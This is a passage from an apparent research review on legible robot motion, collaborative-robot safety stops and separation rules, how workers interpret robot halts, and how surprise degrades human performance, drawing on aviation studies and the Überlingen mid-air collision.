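They handled hidden stretches similarly. While an object blocks the observer's view of the arm, the arm's motion can't affect what the observer infers, so the planner doesn't exaggerate there and can exaggerate more where the arm is visible. In large user studies, paths planned for a viewpoint or for a blocked view were significantly more legible than paths that assumed an all-seeing observer. *Legible Robot Pointing* reports that optimising a robot's pointing gesture never made it less clear, but how much it helped also depended on where the observer was.

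A person may miss most of a mobile robot's movement. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) describes a simulated restaurant in which a robot waiter approached one of two tables. Five diners sat around one table, facing different ways. When the robot came to their table on a standard legible path, the diner with the worst view could see it for only 25% of the time, while another diner could see it the whole time. A standard legible planner exaggerates the early part of the path, which may be the part that a diner misses.

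Taylor and colleagues gave more weight to the points near the centre of a chosen diner's view. This raised the worst-placed diner's share of the path to 43%, and another diner's from 41% to 100%. They then showed first-person videos to 300 people online, who moved a slider to indicate which table they thought the robot was approaching. When the diner's view was partial, people had the right answer for longer with the tailored paths.

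*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner that recalculates the path as the robot moves and the observer's head turns. In a test, 132 people watched videos of a simulated robot. They identified its target more often than with an ordinary planner during the first and second quarters of the path, but not during the third, by which time the ordinary path had also made the target clear. The researchers warn that avoiding any resemblance to the wrong paths can make the robot zigzag. People might well find a zigzagging robot harder to understand, even if its path has a high legibility score.

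### Several observers at once

Tailoring a path to one person can make it worse for somebody else. In the restaurant study, people did less well when they watched a path designed for another diner at the same table. Distance from the intended diner did not predict the loss on its own, and what each person could see of the room mattered more. A planner therefore needs the layout of the workspace as well as people's positions.

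In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues give each observer a region they can see and a weight between −1 and 1. The robot tries to be clear to observers with positive weights and to mislead or avoid those with negative ones. In the simplest case, one observer with a positive weight could see only part of the area. A path that maximised ordinary legibility curved away from that part and scored 0.333 for this observer, while a straight line scored 0.440. Their planner scored 0.452, so planning for the observer's view gained very little over going straight.

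With a friendly and a hostile observer, the outcome depended on how much their fields of view overlapped. In one layout, the robot could show itself to the friendly observer and avoid the hostile one entirely, and the friendly observer's score rose from 0.438 to 0.540. In another, the hostile observer could see everything the friendly one saw, so misleading the hostile observer also misled the friendly one. The friendly observer's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390, even though the planner gave that observer four times the weight. All these scores were computed for observers who never move, and no people took part.

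Hostile observers are probably uncommon at an assembly bench, but the overlap problem also affects people with good intentions. Everyone who can see an arm sees the same movement, so the arm can't signal different things to different people. The planners described here are also built on the assumption that all observers want to know the robot's goal. When an arm halts, the worker beside it needs to know whether it will restart, and a technician across the room needs to know whether it is broken, but one motion is unlikely to convey both.

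### When the robot may be mistaken

In shared control, unlike in the cases so far, the robot has to infer the user's goal, and legible motion shows the user which goal it has inferred. Liu and colleagues combined legible motion with a rule for dividing control. While the robot's confidence is low, the joystick counts for 60% of the combined movement. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the target, the joystick's share can fall to 20%, and if the user lets go, the robot takes over completely.

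The 15 people who tested the physical arm steered less with legible assistance, and rated it as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, against 5.1) and as better collaboration (8.2 against 5.3). In simulation, Liu and colleagues had paused the robot to ask participants what they thought it was doing, but they didn't do this with the real arm because stopping it halfway could have been unsafe. The physical test therefore doesn't directly show that people understood the robot correctly.

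The simulation also suggests that more legibility does not always improve collaboration. Raising legibility from medium to high increased the average intuitiveness rating from 6.7 to 8.4, but the collaboration rating stayed at about 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should tune legibility to the task instead of maximising it. A robot that is confident but wrong was not tested, and this is the most worrying case for safety because the user would have as little as a fifth of the control to resist the mistake.

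Whether people act on a visible mistake seems to depend on the robot's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and let them push it to a better position whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, which made six conditions with ten people in each. Every participant watched 64 attempts.

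People failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's errors but only 3% of the good robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the good robot too much and miss more of its errors. People also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the attempts that the good robot would have completed successfully, against 2% for the poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the poor robot needed three times as many corrections, but people missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against it.

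An unexplained safety halt can look like an error. If the pattern carries over to such halts, people may be quickest to override a system that normally works well, even when it has stopped for a good reason.

Legibility, by contrast, had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, and the study found no evidence that it led them to step in earlier. With ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Legibility may also have made little difference because people stepped in so late. With legible or predictable motion, they typically did so when only about 4% of the poor robot's path remained, or about 15% of the good robot's. By then the goal is clear from almost any path, so people would gain little from legible motion making a mistake visible earlier.

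### The case for predictable motion

These results make a fairly strong case for predictable motion wherever nobody needs to coordinate with the robot. Exaggerated movements take longer and can look odd or pushy. In the tea-making experiment, legible motion saved no time when the cups stood well apart. Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider predictable motion for a robot that makes many mistakes, because people's extra physical effort led less reliably to precise corrections when such a robot moved legibly. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single comparison in a small study.

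*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion and fallback behaviour become more predictable as its uncertainty increases, with added cues to clarify its next action. Regular co-workers can learn to recognise a fallback that looks the same every time, which they couldn't do if the robot devised a new, expressive way to stop on each occasion.

Predictable motion informs only people who already know what the robot is doing, so it does not inform a new worker or a visitor crossing the floor. The hallway study shows how easily a designer can misjudge what people need to know. The destination robot took the path that anyone who knew its goal would expect, but people rated it lowest for competence and had the most trouble getting past it.

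Yammanuru and colleagues describe one compromise, an earlier navigation planner by Bastarache and colleagues that gives more weight to legibility in ambiguous situations and to efficiency in the rest. This seems sensible, but the robot has to recognise when a situation is ambiguous to the people around it. It must use its observer model to do that, so if the model is wrong, the robot will also be wrong about when it needs to be clear.

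## How collaborative robots slow and stop, and how workers react

A motion planner can choose a legible path, but near people a separate safety system limits the robot's speed along it and can stop the robot. *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper's paper on Amazon's mobile warehouse robots, points out that a triggered safety system typically causes an emergency stop. The stop overrides whatever considerate motion the designers intended. Legible motion can therefore end just when the safety action begins, leaving the worker to interpret the slowing or stopping without it.

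### The main safety functions

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm designed to work near people without a fence. Its safety functions are the parts of its control system meant to prevent injury.

A monitored standstill holds the arm still with its motors powered while the system checks that it doesn't move. A worker can reach in to load a part, and the arm can resume quickly afterwards. Speed and separation monitoring limits the arm's speed according to its distance from the nearest person, so that it can always stop before contact.

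Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to cause serious injury. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the resulting speed limit as:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

F_max is the largest force permitted on a body part, k is the part's stiffness, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The formula models the body part as a spring and gives the speed at which a collision would compress it until the force reached F_max. With invented values of 200 newtons, 50,000 newtons per metre, 5 kg for the robot and 1 kg for the body part, the speed limit is 0.98 metres per second.

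This formula does not include distance, so an arm that relies on force limiting alone doesn't slow down when someone approaches. The worker may see no sign of a safety function until the arm touches them.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot. The second part, available in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the whole installation, including the tool, the task and the safeguards. This second part incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots, and has a mandatory annex on separation distance.

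Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless when carrying a box of tissues may be dangerous when carrying a hot metal bolt. Researchers still use the term. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) applies "cobot" to arms designed to share a space with people through separation monitoring, force limiting or hand guiding, in which a person steers the arm directly.

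According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed both parts of the standard as harmonised standards in September 2026, so authorities presume that equipment built to them meets the safety requirements they cover. Nelson Shea (2025) says in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. The change probably makes robots safer, but an arm may also slow down or stop for more reasons.

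The standard also distinguishes four kinds of stop, and an annex in its second part compares the stop functions. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a safety function triggers a protective stop automatically. The new edition adds a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this is partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop at such times. The fourth kind is a monitored standstill. A worker at the bench sees a motionless arm in all four cases.

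Some stops end automatically when the person moves away, and others last until somebody resets the system. Both parts of the standard have clauses on status indicators, warning devices and restart interlocks, which keep a machine from restarting before it should.

### The separation rule, term by term

Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, state the rule for speed and separation monitoring as an inequality. It assumes the worst case, in which the person rushes towards the arm while the arm moves towards the person:

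$$v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon \;\le\; d$$

- The first term is how far the person could travel before the arm comes to rest. The person's assumed top speed, v_h, is 2 metres per second. T is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, 0.1 seconds. The arm then takes v/a seconds to brake from its speed v, where a is its deceleration, 5 metres per second squared.
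- The second term, vT, is how far the arm travels before it starts to brake.
- The third, v²/2a, is how far it travels while braking.
- The error in sensing the person's position, ε, is 4 millimetres.
- The measured gap between person and arm is d.

With these values, the rule becomes 0.1v² + 0.5v + 0.204 ≤ d. Solving it for v gives the highest speed the arm may have at each distance:

| Gap | Permitted arm speed | Allowance for the person's movement | Allowance for the arm's movement |
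|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.27 m/s | 0.71 m | 0.29 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.53 m/s | 0.41 m | 0.08 m |
| 0.25 m | 0.09 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.01 m |
| 0.204 m | 0 | 0.20 m | 0 |

Most of the gap the arm must keep from a person allows for what the person might do. A worker who is sitting still sees the arm slow to a crawl because the rule assumes they could lunge at any moment. The allowed speed also falls steeply at close range. If a hand moves from half a metre away to a quarter of a metre, the arm has to slow to about a sixth of its speed.

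The worker can see the robot slow down but can't see the rule that slows it. Tusseyeva and colleagues covered the person with 14 imaginary spheres and the robot arm with seven, and measured the gaps between them. If any sphere on the arm exceeded its limit, the fixed-path program slowed every joint in proportion. A worker watching the gripper might therefore see it slow down because their elbow is close to a different part of the arm.

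The rule can also look different from one installation to the next. If detection and reaction took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the arm would have to stop at 0.40 metres instead of 0.20. Tusseyeva and colleagues limited the arm's speed in every direction, so it slowed even when moving away from the person, whereas Tonola and colleagues limited only its speed towards the person. Both teams adjust the speed continuously, but Tusseyeva and colleagues note that most factories use distance thresholds, so workers there see the arm change speed suddenly at an invisible line. A worker who has learned to read one arm may therefore misread another, even if both follow the same rule.

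### One rule, four kinds of motion

Tusseyeva and colleagues tested how much these differences matter to people. They recruited 48 students and employees of a university in Kazakhstan, aged 18 to 38. Each participant sat at a table and sorted small parts into boxes with one hand, while a lightweight robot arm moved cubes from one side of the participant to the other. The two tasks were independent. Twelve cameras tracked markers on the participant's suit, and a wristband measured heart rate.

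Each participant worked beside the robot for four minutes under each of four programs, without being told how the programs differed. All four enforced the separation rule, though the replanning programs used a slightly stricter version.

The fixed-path program always moved the arm along the same route and slowed or stopped it when the person was too close. The replanning program recalculated the arm's motion every 50 milliseconds, so it could lift the arm over the person's hands or swing it farther away. When nobody was present, the arm moved almost identically under both programs.

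The other two programs added a limit based on heart rate. The researchers first measured each participant's average heart rate while they worked beside a motionless arm, and updated this baseline between rounds. They then multiplied the permitted speed by:

$$\max\left(1 - 0.5\,\sigma,\; 0\right), \qquad \sigma = \max\left(\frac{HR - HR_0}{20},\; 0\right)$$

HR is the current heart rate in beats per minute and HR₀ is the baseline. A rise of 10 beats per minute cut the permitted speed by a quarter, and a rise of 20 halved it. Slowing the arm was meant to calm nervous people by giving them more time.

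The replanning arm took 11.8 seconds to move a cube, and the fixed-path arm took 20.0 seconds. The two were about equally fast with nobody there, so the fixed-path arm must have lost at least eight seconds of each cycle to slowing and stopping. People still ranked it safer, giving it an average rank of 2.15, where 1 is the safest of the four. The replanning arm had the worst average rank, 2.77.

The heart-rate limit did not help. It lengthened the cycle to 13.5 seconds for the replanning arm and 22.6 seconds for the fixed-path arm. With the fixed-path arm, it also slightly lowered people's average rating of how safe they felt, from 4.31 to 4.08 out of 5, and made them report more nervousness. With the replanning arm, it made no significant difference to how people felt.

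Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that the extra slowing led to more frequent stops, which made people nervous. A related explanation, which they did not test, is that the slowing was hard to understand. A worker can see that the arm slows as their hand gets close to it, but cannot see the cause when it slows because of their pulse.

These effects are small. The two differences on the fixed path were only just significant (p = 0.041 and 0.049), and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking is stronger evidence (p = 0.004), but the questionnaires after each round showed no significant difference between the fixed-path and replanning arms. Average heart rate did not differ between the programs either, which also counts against the idea that stops made people nervous, raising their pulse and causing more stops.

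The researchers caution that the replanning arm was faster partly because participants blocked its path for seconds at a time, and that waiting might work better when interruptions are brief. They also think people already felt very safe beside such a small, slow arm, so slowing it further could do little to make them feel safer. They list a study with industrial workers as future work.

### Why other experiments point the other way

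*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) found that people worked faster and felt more comfortable with a robot that planned its motion around them than with one that took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, they finished a joint task 5.6% sooner, spent 19.9% more time moving at the same time as the robot, and kept 15.1% farther from it. They also felt safer and were more satisfied with the robot as a teammate.

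Participants felt safer with an adaptive robot in one experiment and less safe in the other. Lasota and Shah compared theirs with a robot that took the shortest path, while the fixed-path arm in the later study visibly slowed down to give way to people. The tasks also differed. When a person and a robot share a job, a robot that keeps out of the way helps the person finish it. Tusseyeva's participants had their own job and gained nothing when the arm moved its cubes faster.

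Speed may matter most. The replanning arm moved away from people partly because the rule let it go faster at a greater distance, so it was both faster and harder to predict than the fixed-path arm. The experiment can't separate the effects of speed and unpredictability.

*Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (Koppenborg, Nickel and colleagues, 2017) separated these two factors in a virtual-reality industrial workplace. People performed worse when the robot's path was less predictable, and they reported a higher task load and more anxiety when it moved faster. This suggests that Tusseyeva's participants may have disliked the replanning arm's speed more than its changing path. Comparing the replanning arm with a fixed-path arm moving at the same speed would test this directly.

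People in virtual reality know that the robot can't hit them, and both speeds were fairly high, at 0.75 and 1.4 metres per second. But *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* (Story, Webb and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect with a real arm operating within safety guidelines. Its 83 participants, about half of them from an aerospace company and its training centre, fitted pipes that the arm brought to them. Their workload rose with the arm's speed but did not depend significantly on the distance it kept when avoiding them. Neither speed nor distance significantly affected trust, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the extra workload. The researchers attribute the lack of effect on trust to the arm's small size and high success rate.

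DGUV, the German accident insurers' association that ran the virtual-reality research, warns that this kind of strain makes human error more likely, and that workers who come to dislike a robot may become less willing to follow safety rules.

How an arm slows down may matter as well as how fast it moves. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people who watched a large robot approach preferred that it slow down gradually rather than arrive faster and slow abruptly. This preliminary finding could help explain why extra stops might make people uneasy even when the average speed is lower. It also supports using the continuous version of the separation rule instead of the thresholds common in factories.

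Engineers still have good reasons to prefer replanning. The planner built by Tonola and colleagues estimates how much the safety rule would slow the arm along each possible path, and takes that delay into account when choosing between them. For example, if the direct path normally takes two seconds but a nearby person would slow the arm to a third of its speed, the planner counts the path as six seconds and chooses a four-second detour instead. In simulations and real experiments, the method was up to 60% more efficient than standard approaches.

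The detour may be harder than a slowdown for a worker to recognise as a safety action. A worker can learn that an arm slows when they lean in and speeds up when they lean back. If the arm takes a different route to avoid slowing, the worker may not be able to tell whether it is making room for them or starting a different task. The planner could use the observer models used to generate legible motion to penalise detours that suggest the wrong purpose, but its cost function contains only the expected time.

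### Getting used to the arm

People quickly become more comfortable beside a cobot. Tusseyeva and colleagues assigned two participants to each of the 24 possible orders of the four programs, so they could separate the effect of time from that of the program. The average rating of perceived safety rose from 3.91 after the first four-minute round to 4.27 after the second and 4.30 after the third. Participants were also less nervous in the fourth round than in the first.

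Previous experience with robots made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that newcomers adapted quickly, but only 14 participants had much experience, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Participants could become comfortable with the arm without learning to interpret its movements. The program changed every round and nobody explained it, so they had little chance to learn how any one program behaved and may have learned only that the arm didn't hit them.

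Workers who are comfortable with a cobot may also pay less attention to it. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) reviewed 61 studies and reported that people who trust a cobot more tend to supervise it less. A worker who is not watching the arm will miss what happened just before it stopped, which is often the best clue to why it stopped.

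We can learn little from most of this research about people who work beside a robot for years. In *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Bassi, Orso and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies, of which only two took place in real workplaces. They could identify only 61 of the 1,031 participants as workers, although the studies did not give the occupation of about half. The studies that Hopko and colleagues reviewed had about 21 participants on average, excluding four unusually large samples. Few of them examined how people's states of mind affected the system's performance, and only 18 described the training participants received.

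### Lights, sounds and displayed reasons

Designers can also use signals other than motion, such as a projection of the protected zone on the table or floor, which shows people where their presence will affect the arm. The projection is simple when thresholds are fixed, because the zone has a fixed edge.

Under the continuous rule, how close a person can come before the arm must slow down depends on the arm's planned speed. With the values used by Tusseyeva and colleagues, the distance is 0.48 metres at a planned speed of 0.5 metres per second and 0.80 metres at 1 metre per second. An accurate projection of this zone would have to grow, shrink and travel with the arm. A designer might reasonably choose a larger, fixed zone that people can learn, although the arm would work more slowly.

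There is some experimental evidence that added signals help. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021) had two groups of people share a task with an industrial robot in virtual reality. The robot had added communication channels for only one group. That group produced more and had fewer collisions with the robot. The groups also differed significantly in how safe they felt.

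Counting output and collisions gives better evidence than asking people whether they liked the signals. But the study compared a robot that communicated with one that did not, so it doesn't show what displaying the reason for a stop would achieve by itself. People may also take more risks with a virtual robot than with a real one.

People do not always understand a robot's signal lights. Fraune and Knepper had 16 participants walk behind and towards a cart-carrying robot. It signalled turns with strips of light at the top, at the bottom or in both places, or had no light signals. Some participants recognised the lights as indicators like a car's and found them useful. Others did not realise what they were, and one suggested adding brake lights and "a real turn signal".

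Adding more signals can also make people less certain. In a later study with eight workers, each person focused on whichever of the robot's signals made most sense to them, such as its motion, lights, sounds or eyes. They were uncomfortable not knowing what the other signals meant.

A useful display on a halted robot arm would probably show what has to happen before it restarts. A worker who reads "Waiting for your arm to move away" learns why the robot stopped and what will let it restart, and one who reads "Press reset to continue" at least learns that it won't move by itself. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments above did not compare such messages, but it fits the hallway results.

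Warehouse workers also asked for robots to beep at blind corners and when people came too close, because a loaded cart takes time to stop. A beep triggered at a fixed distance could easily have the problem that Klein and colleagues described for threshold alarms, sounding too often in a busy aisle and too late for someone with a heavy load.

### What warehouse workers make of a stop

Amazon's robots are a useful test because most of the people around them are co-workers rather than users. These workers move their own carts through the same aisles, don't assign the robots' tasks and can't easily avoid the robots. Fraune and Knepper combined a focus group of 24 workers, a shift that one researcher spent moving carts, and three studies around real robots. Workers cared most about how the robots moved. In the study of lights, they mentioned motion twice as often as safety, even though the study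 wasn't about motion.

When the robot halted abruptly for no apparent reason, one participant took this as a sign of good brakes and concluded, "I think it could stop for a person." But the participant had no information about whether the robot could detect people. The unexplained stop made the robot seem safer than the evidence justified, and someone who believed it would stop for them might step in front of it.

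In the same warehouses, robots sometimes mistook reflections from the shiny floors for objects, and their safety features made them slow down or stop. A person nearby could easily and wrongly think that the robot had stopped for them.

In another study, 20 people acted out encounters between workers and robots in groups. Most groups wanted the robot to stop at least briefly to show that it had noticed someone, though some suggested a beep or a movement of the robot's eyes instead. A brief stop is a natural way to acknowledge a person, but it only works as a signal if the robot rarely stops for other reasons. If reflections also make it stop, a sound or light used only for detected people would be more reliable.

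Workers wanted the robots to move consistently, with few jerks, in straight lines, at a steady distance from the walls and without suddenly reversing. Many also wanted robots to give way to people, especially those with heavy loads or a poor view. These wishes can conflict, since a robot that gives way has to leave its usual path, and workers seemed to put consistency first. Most initially assumed that the robots were too simple to take account of people, and were willing to adjust their own movements if the robots behaved dependably. They also asked for training, particularly when the robots' behaviour changed.

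None of the participants proposed anything like the exaggerated paths of legible motion. When they played a robot meeting a person head-on, they signalled with imaginary indicators or waved towards the side they would pass on. Legible motion might still work in a warehouse, because people may benefit from a cue they wouldn't think to ask for, as the distracted walkers in the hallway seem to have done.

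The samples were small, and a single researcher sorted the comments into themes. Fraune and Knepper also warn that the recommendations are untested and that people may dislike a behaviour they asked for once they experience it. The heart-rate experiment gives some support to that warning. Slowing the robot down for a nervous person made it less productive and did not make people feel safer, even though it sounds considerate.

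## How surprise at a safety system leads to human error

A puzzling stop in a warehouse usually causes only a delay, but misreading a safety action can be fatal when people have only seconds to respond. Most of the detailed evidence comes from aviation, where simulators and flight recorders capture what people did second by second.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a fast bodily reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone watching a friend overinflate a balloon expects it to burst but still flinches when it does, and a quiet change on a display can surprise a pilot without startling them.

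*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a review and training trial by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), reports that the startle reflex lasts no more than about 1.5 seconds. The reflex interrupts whatever the person was doing, for up to 3 seconds in simple tasks and 10 seconds in complex movements. Surprise usually lasts longer, because the person has to work out what is going on.

A robot arm that halts with a loud clack may both surprise and startle people, while an AI agent that goes quiet can only surprise them, because the absence of something can't startle people. Making a stop gentler may therefore reduce startle but leave people just as confused.

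Most surprises do no harm. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used a survey of 200 airline pilots, who each experienced an estimated three automation surprises a year. In 90% of the cases they described, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case led to damage.

### From surprise to error

*Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) explains the harmful cases using the idea of a frame, a mental structure built from experience that links what a person perceives and guides what they expect and do next. While the frame fits the situation, people can act quickly and with little effort.

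When something clearly doesn't fit a person's frame, they are surprised and have to explain it. They may decide that they misread the situation, add a detail to the frame, or replace it. Replacing the frame takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it even when the evidence warrants it.

Stress makes a surprise harder to handle. People's attention narrows to whatever is most conspicuous, which may not be what matters most, and they struggle to hold several facts in mind or switch between tasks. They prefer familiar, simple solutions, and may follow an authority or a protocol despite signs that it is wrong. As a result, they may abandon a trained procedure or apply one meant for a different problem. They may also undo an automated action, which the system then repeats.

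A mistaken belief about what is happening can cause errors even without stress. In two experiments, Landman misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was tilting, then asked them to level it using the instruments. Some steered the wrong way, and did so too quickly for overwhelming surprise to be the cause. They had apparently read the instruments to fit what they already believed.

A worker who mistakes a safety stop for another jam makes the same kind of error. The stop fits what the worker expects, so the worker is surprised only when the arm restarts.

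### Twenty pilots and the same stall

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured how much surprise disrupts a procedure that people have just practised. Twenty airline pilots, with about 7,000 flying hours on average, practised recovering from stalls in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

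Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. Once, the researchers told them it would happen when they crossed a landmark. The other time, the pilots believed they had moved on to a study of sensory illusions, and the stall began as they looked away from their displays to rate how sick they felt. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

The researchers used the simulator's data to check four parts of the recovery procedure:

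| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Push down enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

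All four differences were statistically significant. On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four parts when they expected the stall and 1.0 when it surprised them. Fourteen of the 20 did worse when surprised, and the other six did equally well. The biggest drop was in how many pilots began by lowering the nose, the action that starts to end the stall.

The pilots' average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute both times. This suggests that having to find a new frame hurt their performance more than panic did. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the coming task and having to switch.

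The surprised pilots were also looking away, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of surprise. Their first response took 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, and distraction probably caused some of that delay. But the combination is realistic for people beside a robot or an AI agent, who are usually busy with something else when it stops.

Every pilot recovered the aircraft safely, even those who missed steps. Many also missed steps when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that their practice session was too short to make the pilots proficient, and that fully trained pilots might be less affected by surprise.

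### Training for the unexpected

Varied practice seems to help. In another experiment in her thesis, Landman had two groups of ten pilots practise handling engine and rudder failures. One group faced the failures in mixed order and changing conditions, with little warning. The other repeated them in constant conditions, and instructors always told them what was coming and how to respond.

Both groups then flew an unfamiliar scenario that combined several failures. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The groups were small, and the test came soon after the practice, so it's unclear how long the benefit lasts.

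Teaching people a routine for managing surprise has had more mixed results. Landman gave 12 pilots a short checklist: relax, call out the basic flight data, describe the problem and make a plan. They made better long-term decisions than 12 pilots without it, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early. When an airline taught its pilots a simpler routine, turning the head slowly from the side window across the instruments to the other pilot, very few used it.

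NLR tested a similar technique with 40 pilots from the airline KLM and found that they gathered information more effectively after an unexpected event. Classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone, but pilots would need repetition to keep the skill.

The warehouse workers who wanted training whenever their robots' behaviour changed may have been right. The varied-practice experiment suggests that such training should include unexpected stops with different causes.

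### Competing accounts of automation surprise

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts in a way its operator did not expect. Researchers disagree about what usually causes it. Some emphasise the operator's poor mental model of the system, and others a display that hides what the system is doing. A third account attributes the surprise to a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, rather than to either alone.

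Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 incident reports from airline crews and found some support for all three. They could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. In 66% of these it was the pilots' own actions, which seems to point to poor mental models. But in 72% of the cases where the pilots' actions led to the surprise, they were responding to something else when they made the mistake, most often an air traffic control instruction.

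The displays also contributed. In 64% of all the reports, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. Trippe and Mauro point out that typical cockpit displays don't clearly show the path the automation will follow, so a programming error can stay hidden until the aircraft is well off course. They conclude that no single remedy would work and recommend better training, predictive displays and changes to air traffic procedures.

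De Boer and Dekker used their survey to compare two models. In one, operators trust reliable automation too much and stop paying attention. In the other, people continually try to make sense of a complicated system, and surprise comes when their understanding of it no longer fits. They argue that the answers favour the second model. For example, 59% of the pilots who described a surprise said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and 89% had noticed the problem themselves.

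This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because pilots can't report surprises that nobody noticed. In the reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, air traffic controllers spotted 63% of course deviations before the crew did. In de Boer and Dekker's study, excessive trust made up only 12% of the 315 causes that pilots listed, but pilots mentioned it in 38 of 180 events, or 21%. Pilots most often named a system malfunction as the cause, but de Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as a lack of understanding.

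The accounts hardly conflict when applied to someone who works near an automated system without operating it. The colleague waiting for the half-moved database table has no training on the agent, no display of its plans, and no role in the agent's arrangement with the developer.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It first warns crews of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

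BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev has just begun its descent, and the Boeing soon begins its own. |
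| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide. |

The controller could not see the instructions TCAS gave either crew and depended on the pilots to report them. The Boeing crew's report came 23 seconds after the instruction, because the captain was briefly alone at the controls and then the radio channel was busy. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, concluded that the danger was over, and turned to another aircraft that was calling on a different frequency.

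The BFU judged that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also acted. TCAS could also have prevented it alone. Together, their instructions sent both aircraft down, and the controller couldn't see the ones from TCAS.

The controller had lost another safeguard without knowing it. Maintenance work had disabled the usual conflict alert on the screen, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing indicated that the alert was off, so the display looked the same as it would have if there were no conflict.

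The Tupolev's crew kept descending because the captain chose to follow the controller, not because the warning was illegible. They heard the instruction to climb, and a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed it out twice. The warning didn't surprise them either, since they had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions.

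Staffing and planning were also at fault. A single controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The main telephone system was switched off, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict coming couldn't get through.

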